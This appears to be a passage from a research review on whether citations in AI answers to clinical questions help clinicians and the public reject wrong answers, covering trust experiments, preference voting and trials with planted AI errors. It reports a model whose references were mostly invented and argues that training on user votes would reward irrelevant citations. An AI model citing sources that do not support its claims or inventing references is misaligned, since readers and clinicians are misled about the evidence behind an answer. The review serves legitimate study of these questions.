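Whether consulting sources helps overall depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. If a share *w* of answers start wrong, consulting a source corrects a share *g* of these, and it spoils a share *s* of the right ones, then the number of right answers rises only if

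*w* × *g* > (1 − *w*) × *s*

With *g* at 39% and *s* at 18%, checking helps only if more than about 32% of answers start wrong. The clinicians' own answers met that condition, but a good AI tool is wrong much less often. If it is wrong 5% of the time and *g* stays at 39%, checking helps only if readers abandon fewer than about 2% of the right answers.

Readers of AI answers may well manage that. The participants were giving up their own yes-or-no answers, some of which were guesses, and people may be less willing to give up an answer that comes with an explanation. But they might then keep wrong answers too, which would lower *g*.

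### Finding a good source and using it

Hersh and colleagues found that how well students found relevant articles was not associated with whether they answered correctly. The nurse practitioner students searched about as well as the medical students, but their share of right answers rose only from 31.7% to 34.7%, while the medical students' rose from 32.3% to 51.6%. The remaining errors evidently came from how students used the papers rather than from failing to find them, though the two groups may have differed in background knowledge as well as in appraisal.

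In the 2013 experiment, McKibbon and colleagues asked the doctors to pick the three articles that mattered most to each answer. Only 47% of the original treatment studies they picked met basic standards, such as random assignment and adequate follow-up, and only 34% of the treatment reviews met basic standards. These doctors also rated research papers for a McMaster University programme, so they were probably better than most doctors at judging studies. The search results may have contained few good studies, but half the searches used a filter that favours randomized trials, and the doctors' choices were no better with it.

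Preddie relays several possible reasons for the poor result in 2006, including bad choices of source, lack of time and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The doctors spent an average of 13 minutes searching for answers to both questions combined. The protocol by van der Vegt and colleagues misreads the same study, citing it for an average of 13 minutes per question.

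A search can also raise confidence more than accuracy. McKibbon and colleagues describe a study of 33 emergency medicine residents who used Google to answer questions. After searching, the residents gave more right answers and slightly more wrong ones, and became much more confident.

These experiments make clinicians look worse than they are, because the researchers decide what counts as right. One of the eight questions in Westbrook's experiment was about nicotine replacement after a heart attack. *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design* (Lau, Coiera and colleagues, 2010) lists the expected answer as "No, use is contraindicated", but Van der Vegt's team later reused the question with the opposite answer. A doctor who found good evidence that the treatment was safe would have been marked wrong in the first experiment and right in the second. Some of the recorded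 right-to-wrong changes may therefore have been sound judgments. For two of the other seven questions, the expected answer was "conflicting evidence", which also depends on what the researchers had read.

### An accurate citation to a flawed trial

Even a skilled reader can miss a flaw that lies several documents away. AskTrip, a service from the medical evidence search engine Trip, writes cited answers. *Negative feedback is the best*, a spring 2026 post by jrbtrip on Trip's blog, describes a complaint about an AskTrip answer on knee osteoarthritis.

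The answer cited four systematic reviews, and two of them included a 2012 trial by Sánchez and colleagues. In the published report, injections of PRGF-Endoret, a preparation made from the patient's own blood, worked better than hyaluronic acid injections. Luis Carlos Saiz and colleagues later found that the report's main outcome differed from the one the researchers had registered beforehand. Switching outcomes after seeing the data lets researchers choose whichever measure favours the treatment. When Saiz's team reanalysed the trial using the registered outcome, they found no significant difference between the two injections.

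An answer could report such reviews faithfully and still mislead. A reader who opened the reviews would find the favourable result. To discover the problem, the reader would have to pick out one trial from a review's list, open its report and compare it with the registry entry, or happen to know of the reanalysis. Saiz himself made the complaint to Trip.

jrbtrip calls the two reviews highly problematic but doesn't report whether their conclusions would change without the trial. Trip was already using a database of retracted papers to score reviews, and this had not caught the problem. The company now plans to add data on reanalysed trials and on journals' formal expressions of concern.

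### Leaving appraisal to editors

Clinicians may not need to appraise studies themselves if they can rely on sources that others have appraised. *A real-world approach to Evidence-Based Medicine in general practice* (Galbraith, Ward and Heneghan, 2017) reviewed 38 studies of general practitioners, most of them British, and found that the doctors preferred such sources. They decided whether to act on a guideline or a colleague's advice more by trust than by critical analysis. Of the doctors whose training was recorded, 31% had learned critical appraisal.

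This division of labour is sensible because an editor can spend days on a trial that a doctor would have minutes for, and thousands of readers benefit. Such sources also cover most of what clinicians ask. In *Clinical questions in primary care*, two researchers answered 91% of 206 questions from doctors in Lisbon using three reference works, BMJ Best Practice, DynaMed and UpToDate. The median time was three and a half minutes, longer than clinicians usually spend, but that included the search, which an AI tool does for them. In a Dutch hospital, according to *Answers to Questions Posed During Daily Patient Care*, doctors found at least a partial answer in 83% of their UpToDate searches and 63% of their PubMed searches. These answers satisfied the doctors, but some may have been wrong.

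The search experiments also offer some support. According to Lau and colleagues, five of the six sources in Westbrook's experiment summarized the evidence. Before searching, the nurses answered 17% of questions correctly and the family doctors 41%, but afterward the professional groups did not differ significantly. Hersh's nurse practitioner students, who had only MEDLINE, barely improved. Summaries may have spared the nurses the appraisal that the students found difficult, although experienced nurses and students differ in many other ways.

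Some evidence suggests that electronic knowledge resources also benefit patients. Maggio, Aakre and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Clinicians' Use of Electronic Knowledge Resources*, combined eight studies that compared patient outcomes with and without these resources. The average improvement was small but worthwhile, at 0.19 standard deviations. The studies varied widely, and across all outcomes, nine of the 15 comparisons between using a resource and using none had potential conflicts of interest.

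But the editors and panels must be good at appraisal too. Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development*, tested 65 health professionals at a workshop to develop national guidelines in Kenya. Half could interpret a risk ratio and a quarter could calculate one. Panels often have specialists to prepare the evidence for them, as this one did, so the guidelines may have been better than these scores suggest. Readers can't always tell, because, as *Type of Evidence Behind Point-of-Care Clinical Information Products* notes, the evidence behind reference works is not always transparent.

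The reply works best for an AI tool that draws only on edited guidelines and reference entries, but the answer must still preserve the editors' judgment of how strong the evidence is. Of the 74 Lisbon questions about specific clinical decisions, only 11 led to a strong recommendation, and 18 led to a weak or conditional one. If "consider" becomes "give" in the answer, the clinician no longer has the editors' judgment. Zhang and colleagues found that about 6% of claims went further than the guideline in some way.

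Many tools mix guidelines with single studies. Suppose an answer cites a guideline for the claim that drug A is the usual treatment, and one trial for the claim that drug B works better in patients over 75. The guideline's panel has judged the evidence for drug A, but the reader has to judge the trial and decide whether it should override the guideline. If the patient is 78, the decision depends on the claim about drug B, yet the reference list numbers both sources the same way. Peer review doesn't settle whether doctors should change their treatment, because a journal's reviewers decide only whether a paper is fit to publish.

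To rely on the editors' work, the clinician would have to know which statements come from an appraised source and whether the decision depends on any that don't. For statements from other sources, the clinician still has to read the study critically or ask someone who can. Guidelines are least likely to cover unusual patients, so answers about them are more likely to be based on single studies.

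## Citations as a sign of credibility

According to the rival account, readers take a citation as a sign of credibility even if they never open it. This isn't necessarily bad, because people rely on such signs all the time and some of them are accurate.

### When a cue is informative

A cue such as a citation helps readers judge a statement only if it is harder to attach to a false statement than to a true one. So if every writer had to pay a dollar per reference, whether the statement was true or false, references would become rarer but no better as a guide to the truth.

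Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of truth with the cue = odds of truth beforehand × P(cue | true) / P(cue | false)

Suppose that 90% of statements are true, which is odds of 9 to 1. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Writer | True statements with a reference | False statements with a reference | Chance that a referenced statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human author | 80% | 20% | 97% |
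| Program with a weak filter | 95% | 80% | 91% |
| Program that references everything | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A human author who makes a false claim usually has trouble finding a paper that supports it, but a program can nearly always find a passage on the right subject. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of nine chatbots' answers about surgery, found that four gave no references by default, but all nine supplied them when asked.

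The companies behind AI programs, unlike the programs themselves, have reputations to lose. That may be one reason invented references are now rare in the clinical tools, since anyone can expose one with a quick search. A misreading of a real paper is much harder to notice, so it is less of a threat to the vendor. A vendor could make citations informative by attaching one only after a separate check that the cited passage supports the statement. The citation would then be as reliable as that check.

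### The random-citation experiment

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested whether citations make people trust an answer more even when the citations are unrelated to it. They recruited 303 people in March 2024 through Prolific, an online study platform. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions on any subject. GPT-4 wrote the answers, software cut them to three sentences, and the participant rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10.

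The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. The citations appeared as bare numerals, and the web address showed only when a participant hovered over one. For the "valid" citations, the software searched Google for the finished answer and used the top results. These were likely to be on the right subject, but nobody confirmed that they supported the answer. For the random citations, the software used addresses from other participants' questions.

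| Citations shown | Answers rated | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one. After adjusting for age, education and similar differences, they estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random citations lowered it by 0.27.

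The abstract states that the gain held even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. After subtracting the penalty, random citations scored only 0.13 points higher than no citations, and the paper reports no test of that difference. The spread of the ratings suggests a standard error of about 0.11, so random citations may have added nothing.

Participants rarely checked the citations, which is better evidence that citations act as a credibility cue. They rested the mouse on a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). For those answers to account for the whole gain in trust of about 0.4 points, participants would have had to rate them about four points higher than otherwise, but they gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Nearly all the extra trust must therefore have come from citation numbers whose addresses participants never saw.

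The same reasoning casts doubt on the penalty for random citations. In nine answers out of ten, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one, so participants had no reason to rate it lower. The 87 people who got random citations may simply have been a little less trusting than the 110 who got valid ones. The analysis treated all ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes chance differences between the groups look significant. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.3, the true standard errors are nearly twice the published ones. The gain from citations would still be significant in that case, but the penalty for random ones would not.

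### What happened when people checked

Answers with random citations that participants had checked averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference was not significant (p = 0.38), but the sample is too small to conclude that looking at the address removes the extra trust. The 193 checked answers include those with valid citations, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to +0.2.

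Participants also chose when to check sources. Someone who finds an answer odd is more likely to check its source, and would probably have given the answer a low rating anyway. Ding and colleagues favour this explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, checking is a sign that trust was already low. Men, liberals and city dwellers checked more than others, and may also rate answers differently.

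Some of the checks may have been accidental. About 58% of participants with five citations hovered over one at least once, compared with 25% of those with a single citation, but a mouse is also more likely to land on one of five citation numbers by accident. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to randomly assign who opens the source.

Participants who had looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers significantly less, which is discouraging if the result holds up.

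### A larger experiment with broken links

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report an experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults. They preregistered it, fixing the analysis in advance. Participants read answers from Google's AI to nine set questions, including how often adults need vaccines. Some saw no references, some saw valid ones, and some saw invented or broken ones.

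References raised both trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend, and their validity made no difference. This is much stronger evidence that citations act as a credibility cue than the result with random citations, because the sample was larger and each participant in the reference group served as their own comparison. However, participants were judging answers to questions they hadn't asked, so they had little reason to follow the links. Explanations may work similarly. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) cite earlier research in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, whether or not that trust was warranted.

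In the earlier example, where 60% of readers accept a wrong answer that has no references, the limit was a rise of about five percentage points among those who don't catch the error. As a rough estimate, if readers accept an answer whenever their trust passes a fixed level, and trust follows a bell curve, the gain of 0.4 points in Ding's experiment would lift acceptance from 60% to about 66%, slightly over the limit. But the ratings were not bell-shaped, and the experiment did not separate right answers from wrong ones, so the true effect on wrong answers could be above or below the limit.

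### What users vote for

Citations also influence which answers people prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, built a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the better answer. Between March and May 2025 they collected more than 12,000 votes. They analysed them with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that a user prefers answer A to answer B:

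P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B + *βx*))

Here *s*A and *s*B are the general strengths of the two chatbots. *x* is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as length, on a normalized scale, and *β* is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The table's last column gives the chance that an answer wins if it is one unit higher on the feature and otherwise evenly matched.

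| Feature | *β* | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.27 | 57% |

For the last two rows, a language model compared claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. The number of citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

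These are correlations, and answer length may explain part of them. Users tend to prefer longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. The irrelevant citations were also less absurd than Ding's random ones, since many led to loosely related pages or to pages from which the chatbot had inferred too much. A user who opened such a page might not have objected.

When Miroyan and colleagues entered a chatbot with search on a general chatbot-voting site, they hid its citations to avoid biasing the votes. It got 143 votes against 156 for the same model without search, with 245 ties. On their own search site, where citations were visible, chatbots with search beat the one without by 126 votes to 90. The visible citations could explain the difference, but people also bring more questions about current facts to a search site, and search helps with those.

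Developers use human preferences to train models and to rank them on public leaderboards. If a company trained a model on votes like these, an irrelevant citation would get about 93% of the reward of a supporting one (0.27 / 0.29) and would be easier to find. The training would encourage more citations but do very little to make them support the answer. In the 2023 audit of search chatbots, the products with the most precise citations seemed least helpful to graders, which suggests the same danger.

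A developer could avoid this by rewarding only citations that pass a separate test of whether they support the claim, or by hiding citations from the people who vote. Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining votes with objective measures of this kind. They also found that the chatbots' scores moved closer together after they adjusted for answer length and the number and type of citations, so the rankings partly reflect how answers look.

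### What is known about clinicians

The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public. No published study appears to have tested whether clinicians' trust in an answer changes when citations are added, or when valid citations are replaced with irrelevant ones. Clinicians might well respond differently, since they are trained both to look for evidence and to respect it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) argues that physicians trust an AI system less when they can't verify its sources and logic, but the paper assumes this rather than testing it.

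Feng and colleagues had 149 physicians compare answers to real clinical questions, randomly assigning them to see either the text alone or the text with citations. But each physician chose between two answers in the same format, so the results show which answer they preferred, not how much they trusted either. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers in both formats.

An answer can evidently seem well sourced without a reference list. Physicians who saw no citations still had to rate which answer had more authoritative sources, and OpenEvidence had its largest lead on this measure, with a share of wins 39 percentage points higher than its share of losses. These physicians could judge only by the wording, such as a mention of a guideline. They also rated which answer was easier to verify, but two physicians looking at the same pair agreed on this only slightly more than chance would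 predict (a kappa of 9%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement).

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a voting site like Search Arena for clinicians only. In 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, bold type and bulleted lists significantly predicted which answer won, but the presence of citations did not. Clinicians may be less easily impressed by citations than the public. However, only three of the twelve models could cite web sources, and *MedArena* recorded only whether an answer had citations, not how many, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

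In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, five hospital physicians in Israel rated answers to their own clinical dilemmas. About 65% of the references from one model, OpenAI's o1, did not exist, yet the physicians were no less satisfied with its answers. OpenEvidence invented no references, and the physicians were no more satisfied with it. The study measured general satisfaction, including clarity and time saved, and with only five physicians it proves little. But if the physicians had been opening the references, they would almost certainly have noticed that most of o1's were fake.

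### The numeral, the journal and the brand

A clinician may trust a cited answer because it has a reference, because the reference names a famous journal, or because of the product's brand. These signals deserve different amounts of trust.

Ding's participants saw only numerals unless they moved the mouse, so the experiment mostly measures the effect of having any reference at all. The source's name has a separate effect. In Search Arena, users slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia, even after adjusting for the number of citations. In the Israeli study, however, physicians' satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to the journals' standing. A journal's name can help readers judge how carefully editors and reviewers vetted a paper, but not whether the AI system read it correctly, so a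 misread trial from the *New England Journal of Medicine* may be more misleading than a misread blog.

Brand is the sign of credibility that is hardest to separate from quality. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in a Stanford–Harvard study, when free to choose, used its tool more than all other outside chatbots combined. That popularity may come from accuracy, habit or price. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) covers 1,315 comparisons, in which Doximity's own tool came out well ahead. The physicians typed their questions into each product themselves, so they knew whose answer they were reading. Feng and colleagues hid the brands, and made the test with citations secondary partly because citation style might reveal a brand. Even so, physicians with OpenEvidence accounts favoured its answers more strongly than physicians without accounts did, perhaps because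 they were used to the style. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians contacted completed it.

The label "AI" seems to matter less to doctors than to the public. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internists in a randomized study gave advice similar ratings and followed it about equally often whether they believed it came from AI or a human specialist. Li and Aral's participants, by contrast, trusted the same information less when they believed AI had produced it.

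Researchers could separate these influences by showing clinicians the same answer with or without references, with references to famous or obscure journals, and with or without a well-known logo on the page. Since the answer itself would not change, any difference in trust would come from these features.

### When trusting the cue is reasonable

The best defence of treating citations as a sign of credibility is that cited answers may be more accurate. If they are, it is sensible for readers to trust them more without checking. Ding and colleagues attached citations to answers that GPT-4 had already written, so the citations were no sign of accuracy. Outside the laboratory, though, a citation usually means that the system has searched for documents, which often improves answers. In Search Arena, the advantage of chatbots with search was clearest on questions of fact.

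This defence works better for choosing a tool than for judging an answer. Someone choosing between a chatbot that searches and one that doesn't can reasonably count citations in favour of the first. But if a clinician uses a tool that adds citations to every answer, right and wrong answers both have them, so their presence can't help the clinician tell which are right.

In medicine, citations are an uncertain guide even to which tools are credible. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, describes how companies market clinical tools as a way to avoid the false statements of general chatbots. Vishwanath and colleagues found that general models did better than clinical tools on examination questions, but Feng and colleagues, who used real clinical questions and a different grading method, found that the clinical tools did better.

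Experience does not reliably correct misplaced trust either. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of users said that encountering false statements from AI had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Some of the 49% may have expected errors all along, while others saw an error and carried on as before.

To find out whether the extra trust in answers with citations matches their extra accuracy, researchers would need to measure both on the same scale. A trust rating of 8 out of 10 can't be compared with an accuracy of 90%, so readers would have to estimate the chance that each answer is right. Experts would then check the answers, and the researchers would compare the readers' estimates with the share of answers that were right, for answers with and without citations.

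Trust can rise more than accuracy and still end up closer to it. Suppose that answers without citations are right 85% of the time and readers put the chance at 70%, while answers with citations are right 90% of the time and readers put it at 88%. Trust is 18 points higher with citations and accuracy only 5, but the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 2. This is a real possibility for the public, because Li and Aral found that people mark down AI answers.

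Average trust can match average accuracy even when readers can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If 90% of cited answers are right and a reader gives each one a 90% chance of being right, the averages match, but the reader doubts the wrong answers no more than the right ones. Researchers would therefore have to report trust in right and wrong cited answers separately. If citations raise trust in both by the same amount, readers are using them only as a sign of credibility.

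Such a study could use the 620 clinical questions that Feng and colleagues have published, along with the answers from four systems. Their physicians judged only which of two answers was better, so experts would first have to mark each answer right or wrong. Other clinicians would then read the answers with or without their references.

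## Whether sources help people reject wrong answers

The last premise of the argument for citations is that checking leads readers to reject wrong answers. To test it, researchers need to show readers correct and wrong answers, with and without sources, and measure how often readers accept each kind.

An experiment that includes only wrong answers could be misleading. If people accepted fewer of them when sources were attached, the sources might have helped them spot errors or just made them warier of every answer. A clinician who rejects every AI answer never accepts a wrong one but gets no help from the correct ones. The experiment therefore has to measure discernment, meaning how much more often people accept correct answers than wrong ones.

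### Telling discernment from distrust

The figures in this table are invented. Each question has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the question right.

| Effect of adding sources | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | Questions right if half the AI's answers are wrong | Questions right if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sources, for comparison | 80% | 60% | 20 | 60% | 78% |
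| People trust everything more | 90% | 70% | 20 | 60% | 87% |
| People trust everything less | 65% | 45% | 20 | 60% | 65% |
| People become more discerning | 85% | 35% | 50 | 75% | 84% |

In the third row, people accept far fewer wrong answers than they would without sources, but they are no better at telling which answers are wrong. Average accuracy, in the last column, can also mislead. When the AI is right 95% of the time, people who just trust it more have the highest average accuracy, even though they accept twice as many wrong answers as the discerning group. A trial can therefore find that cited answers improve decisions even if nobody checked a source.

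### An experiment with sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system that got four of them right and four wrong. Some answers came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search elsewhere.

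| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants who saw a bare answer agreed more often when it was wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. One was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. (It is about half.)

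Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with correct answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Sources therefore helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, which counts against the simplest version of the rival account, that links only make answers more credible.

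However, real cited answers nearly always include an explanation. When a wrong answer had an explanation, adding sources lowered agreement only from 82.8% to 76.9%. Sources also made people more confident when the answer was wrong. For wrong answers without an explanation, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although fewer than a third of participants got those questions right.

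Participants opened a source for about 26% of the answers that came with sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 opened one every time. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't and 19.5% when there were no sources to open. Some of this difference may reflect the kind of person who opens sources. Most of those who opened one still gave the wrong answer, although the page was on the right subject and probably accurate. Participants who opened a source also spent about a minute longer on the question.

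People check more when someone is watching. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while working through questions with ChatGPT. They checked the sources in 30 of the 47 cases that had them. In four of those 30 cases, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

Contradictions within an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. The wrong answer about Brazil was "yes," but its explanation gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and participants agreed with them 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. Readers can notice a contradiction without opening a source. But these were only three questions, which may have differed in other ways, and better models probably contradict themselves less often.

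Two features of the experiment favored sources. First, the links led to real and relevant pages, so a reader who opened them could usually find the right answer. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Second, each participant saw some answers with links and some without, so missing links became a warning sign. Users of a tool that cites sources for everything don't get that warning. In their comments, 29 participants said they had gone against the AI because it gave no sources.

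### When the source is already on the page

In an older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), participants did not need to click. They judged whether claims were true or false. Other people had used facts from Wikipedia to write claims that were as misleading as possible. GPT-3.5 judged each claim and explained its verdict, and it was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants were right in four of the five groups, each with 16 people.

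| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| The AI's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| The explanation, with citations to the passages, and the passages | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The last row is the closest to a cited answer whose sources the reader has opened. These participants spent nearly three times as long on each claim as people who saw only the explanation. They were right somewhat more often when the AI was wrong, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. People who read the same passages without the AI's verdict did better on those claims, at 54%. The verdict may have influenced how people read the evidence, but the groups were too small to establish this.

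The passages did help some people. When participants in the last group answered correctly despite a wrong explanation, they credited the passages 63.5% of the time. When they answered incorrectly despite a correct explanation, the most common reason was misreading the evidence.

People's habits seem to have changed less than AI models have since GPT-3.5. In a 2026 experiment, *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, people answered questions about videos with the help of AI. When the AI gave false but plausible answers, up to 51.3% of participants accepted them without checking the video. That figure comes from the group with long videos, where checking took the most effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also notes that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check.

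### Physicians who had to judge the sources

The best evidence on clinicians comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), which tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each one unaided, then saw an AI system's answer with up to five cited passages from guidelines and a textbook. They could not skip the sources, because they had to mark whether each passage supported the AI's answer before deciding whether to keep or change their own.

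Software highlighted the relevant sentences, so the physicians had much less to read than a full paper. The study therefore tested what happens once physicians have opened a source and have time to read it.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 23 of 521 right answers to wrong ones, so this error, which also appeared in the older search experiments, was fairly rare. The more interesting results are for questions where the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

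| Who was right at first | What the physician did | When no passage seemed to support the AI | When at least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | Switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Only the physician | Kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians who saw that the passages did not support a wrong answer nearly always rejected it. This supports the last premise for readers who judge the source correctly. But in 23 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong and the physician was initially right, the physician thought a passage supported the AI. Most of those physicians then gave up their correct answer. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question.

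Three physicians judged whether the sources supported the answer to each of 192 questions. Based on the published percentages, the majority found support for about 143 of the 168 correct answers (85%) and 11 of the 24 wrong ones (46%). A reader who rejected every answer without apparent support would have caught about 13 wrong answers but also discarded about 25 correct ones. That reader might still have got those 25 questions right, but an apparent lack of support is a better reason to check further than to reject an answer outright.

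The most worrying result, the 35%, is based on only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer. Those who were already persuaded by the answer might have been more inclined to see support for it, in which case persuasion would have caused the rating rather than the other way around.

Chanda and colleagues blame the display of citations more than the physicians' judgment, saying that it made wrong answers look well founded. Their data can't show whether they are right, because every physician saw citations and there was no comparison group that saw only the AI's answer. Without citations, physicians might have kept more or fewer of their correct answers.

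These physicians also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, an advantage that users of clinical tools often lack. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect was particularly strong when physicians saw an AI-written explanation first. A clinician who asks a chatbot before forming an opinion also sees the AI's response first.

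### Flawed advice in randomized trials

In two other trials, researchers planted errors in AI advice to see how often people accepted them. Neither trial varied the citations, so they show how people handle wrong advice but not whether sources help them reject it.

The first, published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional diagnostic resources. The recommendations were free of errors for half the physicians, but for the others, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

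| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the two groups' reasoning scores differed by 14 points. If both groups of physicians did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, their scores on the three flawed cases must have differed by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably had an even larger effect on those who read them.

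Lack of time doesn't explain this result well. The physicians had 12.5 minutes per case, several times what clinicians usually spend on a question, and they could check other sources. Their training in critical evaluation didn't protect them either, though it may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the scores don't show whether physicians with flawed advice scored lower because the errors misled them or because they did not get the good advice the other group received. These two problems would need different remedies.

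The second trial did include a group without AI help. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer 25 examination questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The students had not yet begun their main clinical training. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report based on an unedited early version of the paper, gives these results:

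| Explanations | Questions right | Average confidence on a three-point scale | Wrong answers that matched the misleading option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Misleading explanations more than halved the number of right answers, while correct ones made no significant difference. Both kinds raised confidence by about the same amount. Students who read the misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could not have used their own doubts to decide when to check.

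Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm such students more than correct ones help them. The evidence of harm is strong, but the lack of benefit is odd. Students without explanations seem to have been guessing. Their answers almost exactly match what guessing would produce if the questions had five options, with 20% of answers right and a quarter of the wrong answers falling on any particular wrong option. Students who know so little should gain a lot from a correct explanation. Yet those with correct explanations chose the right option only 23% of the time, while those with misleading explanations chose the promoted option about 64% of the time.

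The correct explanations may not have pointed to an option as plainly as the misleading ones did, although the researchers matched the two for length and format. Whatever the reason, a tool whose correct explanations are almost useless is a poor model of the tools that clinicians use. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial in the same journal, add that the students were taking an artificial test without supervision. In practice, a student can ask a senior doctor.

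### Better checking or better answers

Some trials have found that AI improves clinicians' answers. In *Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI* (Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues, 2026), physicians answered 16 open questions about four clinical cases. They used either Arkangel AI, which retrieves and cites medical sources, or ordinary search. Specialists who didn't know which method each physician had used graded the answers. The median score was 2.83 with the tool and 2.46 without it.

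The result is encouraging but uncertain. Only 71 of the 202 physicians who started the study finished it, and those who dropped out may have differed between the groups. The advantage was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the physicians' backgrounds (odds ratio 2.42, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 7.16).

If the gain from Arkangel AI is real, it could have come from checking the sources or just from better answers. The time per question was similar in the two groups. The tool may not have saved any time, or physicians may have spent the time it saved reading the sources or writing fuller answers. Castano Villegas and colleagues had no group that received the same answers without sources, so their trial can't distinguish these possibilities.

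Comparing the scores of people using an AI tool with the tool's own score can help show whether they reject wrong answers. Someone who copies every answer gets the same score as the tool. To score higher, a person has to replace at least some wrong answers with right ones.

The figures from Chanda and colleagues allow this comparison for the dermatology questions:

| How the final answers were chosen | Right answers out of 736 | Share |
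|---|---|---|
| Physicians unaided | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians with the AI's answers and sources | 608 | 82.6% |
| Copying the AI every time | 644 | 87.5% |
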